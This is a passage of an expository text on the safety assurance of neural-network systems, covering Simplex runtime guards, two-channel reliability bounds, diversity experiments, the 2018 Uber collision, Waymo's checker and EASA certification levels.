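They call this the dependability perspective. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to make the network itself good enough to rely on, through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination. Adversarial training and robustness certificates belong to this approach. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe the contrast as "safe use of AI" against "safe AI". They complain that as systems contain more AI, attention shifts to "safe AI" when it should stay on "safe use of AI".

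In practice engineers mix the two approaches, and safety arguments differ in how much they rely on the quality of the network. Engineers have faced the same choice with commercial programs whose development nobody could inspect. Critical systems sometimes contain such programs, known as "software of uncertain pedigree", and Bloomfield and Rushby say the methods for containing them are very similar to the ones they recommend for networks.

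A guard also has to check only the situation the system is actually in, whereas a verifier has to cover every input in a region before the system goes into service. The guard needs a statement of what is dangerous, which is often much easier to write than the statement of correct behavior that a verifier needs. For example, a few inequalities can express the rule that an unmanned aircraft must stay inside a block of airspace. Parnas allowed heuristics wherever correctness did not depend on their choices, so he could accept a network confined in this way.

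Supporters of trustworthy networks reasonably reply that a guard can make a bad network safe but not useful. A car that misreads every street and stops every hundred metres will harm few people, but it won't get its passengers where they are going. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives have merit when applied well.

### The Simplex design

The best-known recipe for such a guard is Simplex, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha explains the idea with a sorting problem. An engineer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The system runs the fast one first, under three restrictions:

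- It may rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. (Otherwise it could return a million copies of the same number, which is a perfectly sorted list.)
- When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to see whether each item is in order.
- If it takes longer than it should, a timer stops it.

If the fast program runs out of time or fails the check, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final list is therefore correct no matter who wrote the fast program or how badly. Sha points out that even a person could take the fast program's place.

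On a list of a million items, the checker makes just under one million comparisons, which adds about 4% to the work of a fast method such as quicksort. If the check fails, the system runs bubble sort, the slow verified program, which may need about 500 billion comparisons. The system's usual speed therefore depends on the unverified component, but its guaranteed speed depends on the verified one, so anyone who must have the answer by a deadline has to allow enough time for bubble sort.

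A controller that steers or brakes is harder to check than a sorting program, because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex checks only whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command.

1. Engineers build a simple controller whose behaviour they can verify.
2. They work out a set R of recoverable states. From any state in R, the simple controller can keep the system in R indefinitely, and no state in R is unsafe.
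3. At each check, the complex controller proposes a command u.
4. The guard predicts every state that the system might pass through before the next check if it carried out u, allowing for delays and disturbances.
5. If all those states lie in R, the system carries out u. If any lies outside, the simple controller takes over.

If the system starts in R, it stays in R. Suppose it is in R at one check. Either the guard accepts u, in which case every state up to the next check is in R, or the simple controller acts, which also keeps the system in R. The same reasoning applies at every later check.

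This proof does not depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands. They could come from a neural network, a random number generator, or an attacker who had taken over the network completely. The proof therefore holds even if steps 1 to 3 of the argument for exclusion, about abrupt outputs, untested inputs and opaque weights, are all true of the network.

The proof depends on everything else in the system. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the engineers have allowed for. They also need a correct model of the machine. If ice on a wing or a worn brake changes how the machine responds, some states in R may no longer be recoverable, and the guard will then switch too late.

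Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight control software. The normal controller is sophisticated and new to that aircraft, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Neither controller is a neural network, but a network would have the normal controller's role.

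### A braking guard

A guard for a car shows how the switching rule works in numbers. Suppose that a network chooses the car's speed and steering, and that the guard can do only one thing, which is to brake as hard as possible. It receives the car's speed v and the distance to the nearest stationary object ahead, measured by radar. If the brakes take τ seconds to respond, the car first travels vτ. Braking at a rate b then stops it in v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which takes another v²/(2b). The stopping distance is therefore

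vτ + v²/(2b).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with half a second of delay and 6 m/s² of braking, the car needs 10 + 33.3, or about 43 metres, to stop. The guard must therefore act by the time the car is 43 metres from the obstacle. It does so even if the network labels the object "clear road" with 99% confidence, because that label is not among the guard's inputs.

The exact threshold is a little higher, because the guard must also allow for what might happen before its next check. If it checks ten times a second and the network could accelerate the car at 3 m/s² between checks, the car might travel two metres and gain 0.3 m/s in that time. The guard therefore has to act at 46.5 metres.

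The threshold also depends strongly on speed and on the road surface. The table ignores the small correction for the next check.

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry road (6 m/s²) | Stopping distance, slippery road (3 m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s | 13 m | 22 m |
| 20 m/s | 43 m | 77 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 165 m |

If the designers assumed a dry road and the road is slippery, a guard that acts at 43 metres is too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second (51 km/h). Designing the guard therefore requires knowledge of tyre grip, though not of images.

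The guard should rarely have to act if the network is competent. A car that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², needs about 110 metres to stop from the same speed, so it would start braking about 67 metres before the guard's threshold of 43 metres. Covering those 67 metres takes more than three seconds at that speed. At ten images a second, the network processes over 30 images in that time, so misreading one of them need not even cause an abrupt stop.

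Such a guard covers only one sort of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents with human drivers. They also report tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Software may also cause different accidents from those people cause. But although many situations lead to accidents, a car in the last second can essentially only brake or swerve. A small set of guards might therefore cover many causes, if engineers could show that the car would always choose the right response.

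### The geofenced aircraft

Some systems are much easier to guard than a car. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a stated block of airspace, its "geofence". A neural network can fly the aircraft while a conventional navigation system tracks its position. If the aircraft is about to leave the geofence, a conventional guidance system takes control and turns it back. Neither conventional system learns from data, so engineers can assure both as they would any other avionics.

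Suppose the aircraft flies at 30 metres per second and the guard can bank it at 30 degrees. Its turning radius is v²/(g tan 30°), where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, which comes to about 159 metres. If the aircraft is heading straight for the fence, it will get 159 metres closer before it is flying parallel to the fence. A one-second delay adds 30 metres and uncertainty about its position may add another 10, so the guard has to act about 200 metres from the fence. With a wind of 10 metres per second blowing towards the fence, that distance rises to about 300 metres. An aviation authority can check these calculations line by line, and they stay the same when the developers retrain the network.

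The fence prevents only the hazards it was designed to prevent. Two aircraft inside the same block could still collide, and one could still crash into a house, so the fence is enough only if the block is empty of other traffic and the ground below is clear. Designers can often arrange such conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest "virtual cages" for robots and a shuttle bus that runs on its own isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated perception to be safe. These restrictions make a system less useful but provide more assurance, which is probably a good tradeoff for many applications.

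This option is not available on city streets. A guard there has to locate pedestrians, so in practice it usually needs a neural network itself.

### How much a guard improves the odds

Suppose a network fails dangerously on one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the system must act to prevent harm), and its guard also fails on one in 1,000. Both would fail together on one in a million demands only if their failures were statistically independent.

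Multiplying two components' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent, and they usually aren't, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that each component independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and that neither ever fails on an easy one. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall, so multiplying the rates predicts that both will fail on one in a million. In fact both fail on 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of demands, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Experiments with separately developed programs have confirmed that engineers cannot assume independence.

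Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this problem for very simple guards. Their work began with the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, which has two protection systems. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so its assessors required only that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary one is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own.

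For the simple channel, B, Littlewood and Rushby therefore replace the failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect. A perfect channel, in their sense, never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

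P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)
= p_A × p_B.

The first line is pessimistic because it treats an imperfect guard as one that fails whenever A does. The last line needs the independence assumption that, given p_A and p_B, learning that B is imperfect does not change an assessor's probability that A will fail on this particular demand. This is much easier to defend than independence between two failures. Hard demands can make both channels fail together, but whether B contains a fault depends on its design, not on how hard the demand is.

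If each figure is one in 1,000, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. Showing that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million demands without a failure, compared with 3,000 to show that the network fails on at most one in 1,000.

The failure rate of one in a million demands is an average across systems, and an individual system's rate can be much higher. Out of 1,000 guards built to this standard, 999 would never miss a danger, but the remaining one might not help at all, leaving its system to fail on one demand in 1,000. If a whole fleet uses the same guard design, any flaw in that design affects every system. Over a million demands, the fleet will most likely have no failures, but there is a 0.1% chance that it will have up to about 1,000.

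If an attacker can make the network fail at will, p_A rises to 1 and the bound rises to p_B, the one-in-1,000 probability that the guard has any relevant flaw. If the guard has no such flaw, fooling the network does not help the attacker.

For a system that works continuously, Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound with p_A replaced by a failure rate per hour. To reach the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, an engineer could combine a network that does something dangerous once in 100,000 hours with a guard that has one chance in 10,000 of being imperfect. Both figures are demanding, so engineers still have to prove something about the network, though less than they would without a guard.

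### Doubts that the two channels share

The assessors have only beliefs about p_A and p_B, and those beliefs may be connected even if the events are not. If A fails during testing, for instance, an assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make her less confident in B.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some shared fault defeats both channels, such as a wrong requirement. The bound becomes

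C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

In their example, C is one in 100,000, p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, which gives about two failures in 100,000 demands. They chose C partly because British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no figure lower than one in 100,000 for common-cause failures. With C and p_A unchanged, improving the guard from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 lowers the total only from 1.1 to 1.01 in 100,000. Past a certain point, engineers make such a system safer by re-examining the requirements and the shared sensors.

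Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, asked what an assessor can claim if she does not know how her beliefs about the two channels are connected. In their example, she is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and equally confident that B has less than a one in 100 chance of being imperfect. What she can claim depends heavily on what else she knows.

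| What else the assessor can say | Bound on system failure per demand |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 in 20 |
| She is certain that p_A is below 1 in 1,000 and p_B below 1 in 10 | 5 in a million |
| Her average estimates of p_A and p_B are no higher than the two claims | 2 in a million |
| The same, and her beliefs about the channels are independent | 1 in 10 million |

The seemingly absurd figure in the first row arises because her two 5% doubts might be the same doubt. Nothing she has said rules out that in those cases the network always fails and the guard is always flawed. (The second figure follows from their formula. They print 10 in a million, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) The impressive figures that people quote for guarded systems by multiplying probabilities depend on what assessors are willing to say about the cases in which they are wrong.

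An assessor also has to estimate p_B. Littlewood and Rushby think values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible for simple, formally verified components, but they admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. An assessor who relied only on a development method's record would need it to have produced 998 perfect guards in a row to support a figure of one in 1,000.

### False alarms

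A guard is dangerous if it fails to act when it should, but it can also raise a false alarm by acting when it shouldn't. The bound does not cover false alarms, which are much harder to keep rare because the guard can cause one on its own, whereas the system misses a danger only if both the network and the guard fail.

Suppose the braking guard checks the road ten times a second and wrongly detects an obstacle once in ten million checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it brakes for no reason about once in 280 hours of driving. If the car needs the guard once in 10,000 hours, there are 36 false emergency stops for every necessary one. A following driver who is travelling at 20 metres per second and takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of at least 30 metres to avoid a collision, assuming both cars brake equally hard. Some of the 36 false stops may therefore cause the kind of accident the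 guard was supposed to prevent.

Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a monitor is very useful against missed dangers if its probability of imperfection is one in 1,000. If false alarms have serious consequences, the probability that the monitor has faults that cause them may have to be one in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

A guard can even do harm while working exactly as specified. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor checked whether the data on an internal connection were plausible, and its designers had set it to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, so the monitor classed the connection as faulty and reset it, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank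 for a while during the recovery. Verifying the monitor against its specification would not have found this fault, because the fault was in the specification. p_B does not measure whether the designers chose the right thing to check.

Efforts to prevent false alarms can also disable a guard. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. It landed safely in Amsterdam. The computer in charge of moving the fuel had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and generated a warning, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, since the device had less information than the fuel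 computers. They think a better guard would have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much earlier and caused few false alarms.

### Lost availability

An emergency shutdown of a reactor is disruptive and expensive even when it is justified, so nuclear plants usually have a limitation system between the ordinary control system and the shutdown system. The control system runs the plant, the limitation system steers it back if it drifts towards the edge of its safe range, and the shutdown system acts only if both have failed to keep the plant within that range. Engineers assure the shutdown system to the highest standard, but the limitation system does not have to meet that standard because its job is to make shutdowns rare.

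Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same ladder for cars, with a second AI system between the main one and the emergency brake. They also suggest several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. A guard for dense traffic might use radar and brake hard, while one for the motorway could look further ahead and only reduce speed. The car would then need a reliable way to recognise which conditions it was in. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) also provide for separate guards on a system's environment, health and behaviour.

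Guards can also warn developers about a problem before the emergency guard has to act. A car might record every time it passes within a metre of a pedestrian, even if nothing happens. If the count rises in one car, a sensor may be dirty, and if it rises across the fleet, the network or the safety argument may be wrong.

The main system also has to take the guard into account. If the best manoeuvre would trigger the emergency brake, the car has to choose a worse one, just as the 777's normal controller avoids any manoeuvre that its older backup controller could not handle. Stopping is also not always possible or safe. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a stationary car can block an ambulance. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

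Many of these drawbacks arise because simple guards are crude. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a cardboard box on the road. The main system correctly classifies it as a box and prepares to drive over it, but the radar guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. To brake for a child but not for a box, the guard would have to tell them apart, and neural networks do this better than any other component.

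## When the guard also depends on a neural network

If a guard uses a neural network to tell a child from a cardboard box, the proof behind Simplex does not cover the system. The proof holds for any main controller, but only if the guard has correct information about the machine and its surroundings. In city traffic, most of that information can come only from machine learning, so the case for guarded networks is weakest there.

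### What a guard needs to know

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a guard's information into two parts. The *local model* records what is currently around the system, such as lanes, vehicles, people and traffic lights. The *domain model* describes how these things behave, such as how quickly a car can stop and how far a pedestrian can walk in a second. The guard uses the domain model to predict how the local model would change if the car took a proposed action.

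Engineers can write the domain model by hand and check it. For the braking guard, this model is the stopping-distance formula, which gives 43 metres for a car travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road. But if a pedestrian is standing 40 metres ahead and the perception network misses her, the local model contains an empty road and the guard lets the car drive on, even though its formula and code are correct.

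Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if its guard uses no machine learning to perceive or act. The aircraft inside its geofence is an example. A system is *unassuredly guarded* if its guard depends on machine learning, usually for perception. A self-driving car whose guard gets pedestrians' positions from a neural network belongs in this group, even if engineers have verified all of the guard's own code.

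Several published safety layers for cars have this weakness. REDriver compares each proposed path with Chinese traffic law, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is meant to keep the car from creating unsafe situations. Bloomfield and Rushby object that these layers check only actions and take their model of the car's surroundings from the main system, so if the main system misses a pedestrian, the safety layer has no record of her either.

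The two-channel bound for simple guards doesn't help here. It multiplies the main system's failure rate by the probability that the guard is imperfect. A guard that recognises pedestrians with a neural network will certainly make some dangerous mistakes, so that probability is 1 and the bound equals the main system's failure rate. Anyone who claims a lower failure rate for the combined system has to show how often the main system and the guard fail together.

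### Accuracy, not robustness

Most research on adversarial examples aims to make networks robust, but Bloomfield and Rushby remark that safety engineers ultimately care about whether perception is accurate. A network can be perfectly robust around an image and still mislabel it, as with the pedestrian labelled as a lamp post.

A useful claim about accuracy might be that every person within the car's stopping distance appears in the local model within half a metre of their true position, with only one exception in some very large number of occasions. Nobody knows how to establish such a claim by analysis for a learned perception system. Researchers have verified some claims about lane detection, but conventional software can also detect lanes.

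Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, had the same difficulty when they outlined a safety argument for an experimental autonomous vehicle. Designers of safety-critical systems traditionally reduce the trust they place in any one component by adding different components and several layers of defence. The team wrote that they did not know whether this was feasible for machine learning.

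### The arithmetic of two channels

The idea behind diversity is to build two perception systems separately, so that one detects what the other misses. Suppose each misses a hazard on one demand in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss it on

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

of demands, or one in 100 million. Now suppose that 5% of each system's failures have a cause that affects both. The rate at which both fail is then

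0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 9 × 10⁻⁹,

or about five in a million, which is 500 times as high. The second system has reduced the number of missed hazards by a factor of 20 instead of 10,000. Eliminating all the unshared failures would hardly change the result, and neither would a third system that the same causes affect. To come close to one in 100 million, the shared failures have to be extremely rare. If they make up just 0.01% of each system's failures, the joint rate already doubles.

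Testing can't easily show that the shared failures are so rare. To be 95% confident that less than 0.01% of one system's failures are shared by the other, a tester would need to see about 30,000 of its failures, none of them shared. At one failure in 10,000 demands, that takes 300 million demands. But 300 million demands without a joint failure would directly show a joint failure rate below one in 100 million, so assuming independence saves no testing.

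In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at very low failure rates. They also found the subjective arguments for independence too weak to make it an axiom. Testing can support more modest claims. A tester can show that shared failures make up less than 5% of failures by observing about 60 failures, none of them shared, which takes about 600,000 demands at one failure per 10,000.

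### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before the dispute about neural networks. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote separately from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

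Every program passed 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more tests and compared its outputs with those of a program they trusted. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two tests, eight programs failed at once.

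Results varied widely between pairs of programs. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from the University of California failed all of the same tests, so the second provided no protection against the first's failures. Multiplying their failure rates would have predicted that both would fail on three tests in ten million, but the actual rate was more than 1,000 times higher. Other pairs never failed together.

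About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson blamed the students' understanding of geometry rather than the specification. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

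The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that reliability estimates must allow for shared errors, not that using several versions is pointless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

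According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting again with multiple versions of a program because language models make them cheap to write. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share its mistakes.

### What two networks have in common

For networks, some evidence comes from the 2013 digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, in which adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others. The table shows their results for examples whose distortion was increased to 0.1, grouped by how the two networks differed. Each row has two figures because they tested the pair in both directions.

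| Difference between the two networks | Errors in the network that the attack did not target |
| --- | --- |
| Layer sizes | 96% and 98% |
| Training images | 27% and 43% |
| Layer sizes and training images | 22% and 50% |
| (Random noise of the same size) | 2.6% to 2.8% |

Changing the layer sizes gave almost no protection. Training the networks on separate images helped much more, but an attacker who knew only one of them could still have made both misclassify 22% to 50% of the digits. The two networks may not always have given the same wrong label, so comparing their outputs might have revealed some of these errors.

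A different training method also seems to help. With the distortions at their original size, examples made for each of two ordinary networks with two hidden layers fooled the other on 6.6% and 20.3% of the training digits. The same examples fooled a network built on an autoencoder on only 2% and 2.7%. When researchers tried attacks developed on research networks against commercial cars, only two of 30 combinations worked. Companies that develop their systems separately may therefore achieve more diversity than the digit experiments suggest.

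These figures describe deliberate attacks, but two networks can also share ordinary failures. Their developers may use the same public photographs, the same automatic labelling program or the same code. When Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues analysed YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, they found unchecked operations that could load incorrect but plausible weights into a network. A flaw like this could affect any two networks that run on the program, even if their developers trained them differently.

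Some scenes are also hard for every system. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged her for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event, and they add that difficult cases do not seem to become scarcer as developers collect more of them. They still have little doubt that diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, and they cite evidence that groups of perception systems outperform their individual members. But it is hard to show how much a particular pair gains in reliability.

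Combining different kinds of sensor should give more diversity than training a second network on the same camera images. A camera measures reflected light, whereas LiDAR measures distances with a laser, so darkness affects them very differently. But researchers have fooled networks that combine the two. In some experiments they designed a single object whose shape or surface misled both sensors. In others they changed only what the camera received, and the combined output was wrong because the network relied heavily on the camera. Most of these attacks required detailed knowledge of the network, and many ran only in simulation. A second kind of sensor makes an attack harder, but an engineer can't assume that the attacker must fool each sensor separately.

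### The Uber collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, eight radars and a LiDAR. It reported no sensor fault, and nobody had attacked it. The report by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs how the car's software classified her and predicted her path.

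| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
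| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

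The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. Its software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase the braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits a full stop takes about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking just over two seconds before the impact. By then the software had been detecting her for over three seconds and was predicting that a bicycle was moving along the next lane.

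With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then held back any braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the required braking exceeded the limits, so the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 miles an hour.

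The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

Critics of neural networks can point to the labels, which kept changing although the woman was just walking across the road. Defenders can reply that the worst mistake was an ordinary programming decision to discard her earlier positions when the label changed. A tracker that kept them would have recorded something moving steadily towards the car's lane, whatever its label. More stable labels might also have given the software time to build up such a record. But both times a label did persist, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, so stable but inaccurate labels might not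 have saved her.

The collision also shows how redundancy can fail. Radar and LiDAR had both detected the woman, but their reports went through a single fusion stage, the software that combines data from different sensors. Its rules discarded an object's history, which the car needed, whenever the object's label changed. Uber later changed the software to keep that history. Bloomfield and Rushby write that developers now use better fusion methods, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

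The car already had a separate guard, Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving. The two companies thought their radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

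### Simple guards for narrow conditions

The obvious reply to the perception problem is to keep the guard simple, and the Volvo simulation supports this. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider strong assurance feasible for emergency braking if it has a simple sensor such as radar and a narrow operational design domain (the stated conditions, such as place, weather and speed, in which a system may operate). Their example is preventing forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles an hour. American regulators will require emergency braking on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029.

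Emergency braking does not always avoid the perception problem, because some braking systems also use machine learning. Even Volvo's system had to use its radar and camera to classify the woman as a pedestrian.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest separate guards for different conditions. These would cover more hazards, but only if the car chooses the right one. If it selects its motorway guard on a city street, it may lack protections for pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the selector to need machine learning, but they think its task is simple enough for careful training to provide adequate assurance. That seems plausible for telling a motorway from a side street, where a map and a satellite position could confirm the answer, but less plausible for judging how slippery a road is.

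Designers can also change the task, as with the shuttle bus on its isolated track. This is the most convincing solution where available, but it means giving up the goal of driving in ordinary traffic.

### A smaller job for diversity

Diversity is easier to justify if nobody relies on it for safety. Suppose a car's main system would trigger the simple emergency brake once in 100 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby would put a second learned system, with its own perception, between the main system and the brake. It could act first, for example by changing lanes to avoid an unidentified object. If it prevents 95% of the emergency stops, the brake acts once in 2,000 hours. If the two learned systems share more failures than expected and the second prevents only 80%, the brake acts once in 500 hours. Passengers and following drivers would face more hard stops, but the brake would still protect against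 the hazards it covers.

The second system can also have an easier perception task. The main system has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian and judge where each is likely to go. The second system could ignore labels and put a generous box around every object. Such a system would not have depended on how Uber's software classified the woman. Bloomfield and Rushby warn, though, that it is hard to justify the intuition that a simpler model is more trustworthy, and that two local models in one car can cause false alarms when they disagree. Merging the models removes the disagreement but can introduce new faults, as it did at Uber.

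Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a perception system that uses its existing model of its surroundings to predict the next sensor data, and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. Ordinary perception networks instead start with sensor data and infer which objects produced them. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanished from the data, a conventional system might delete it, but this one would look for an explanation, such as a white truck that is hard to see against the clouds and is blocking the view. The car could then change lanes as a precaution. Bloomfield and Rushby took this example from a 2020 Tesla crash in Taiwan. They admit that assurance for the learned parts would still be weak, and they rely on the design only to reduce demands on a conventional backup.

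Their assessment of the main arrangements is as follows.

| Arrangement | Can engineers assure it? |
| --- | --- |
| Learned perception and driving, with no guard | No |
| A guard on actions that uses the main system's local model | No, since one perception error misleads both |
| A guard on actions with its own learned perception | No, unless the system also compares the two local models |
| Several perception systems that build one local model together, with a guard on actions | Weakly |
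| Any of these with a conventional backup guard | Yes, for the hazards that the backup can detect and handle |

### Checkers in current driverless cars

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has adopted the general idea of a separate checker. Its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes an onboard validation layer that verifies the planned paths from the company's learned driving model. In August 2026 the company called this layer independent and non-negotiable. It contrasted the design with pure "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns raw camera images directly into steering commands.

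Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, as saying that even the best models "still hallucinate". He argued that competitors introduce risks by relying on a single end-to-end system. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

In this design, as in Simplex, one component proposes an action and another checks it. But Waymo (2026) describes the checker as "a separate, AI-based safety system", so it is not the conventional guard that Simplex requires. By Bloomfield and Rushby's definitions, a car with only this guard is unassuredly guarded.

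The checker adds more protection when it perceives the road separately from the driving model. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows camera, LiDAR and radar data entering a single learned encoder, a network that combines them for the driving model. If the checker also used this encoder's output, an encoder error could make both miss a pedestrian. Even if the checker has its own perception, engineers still need to know how many failures the two have in common.

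A large fleet can measure the rate of joint failures better than any test track. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles. If every mile contained one occasion on which a missed hazard would cause harm, and no joint failure occurred over that distance, this would show with 95% confidence that joint failures happen on fewer than one in 67 million such occasions. But a company can collect that evidence only by putting its cars on public roads, and it needs assurance that they are safe before it does so.

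## Certification rules and the record of deployed systems

Authorities must decide whether to allow a company's cars on public roads, or its software in aircraft, before those systems have a long record of safe use. They do not ban neural networks outright, but European aviation authorities have so far kept them out of the functions whose failure is most likely to kill people. In the United States, by contrast, a manufacturer can use neural networks to drive a car without federal approval of the design.

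### Where European aviation draws the line

Aircraft engineers give each function an assurance level according to the worst that could happen if it failed. The levels and their usual limits for large airliners are as follows.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
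| C | Much heavier workload for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Slight inconvenience or extra work | 1 in 1,000 |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its position on machine learning in a concept paper of March 2024. For networks trained on labelled examples, it will not at first accept applications in which any learned part has to meet level A or B. For models trained on unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. EASA set these limits because experience is limited and nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of its objectives at the highest levels. It says it will revisit them as experience grows.

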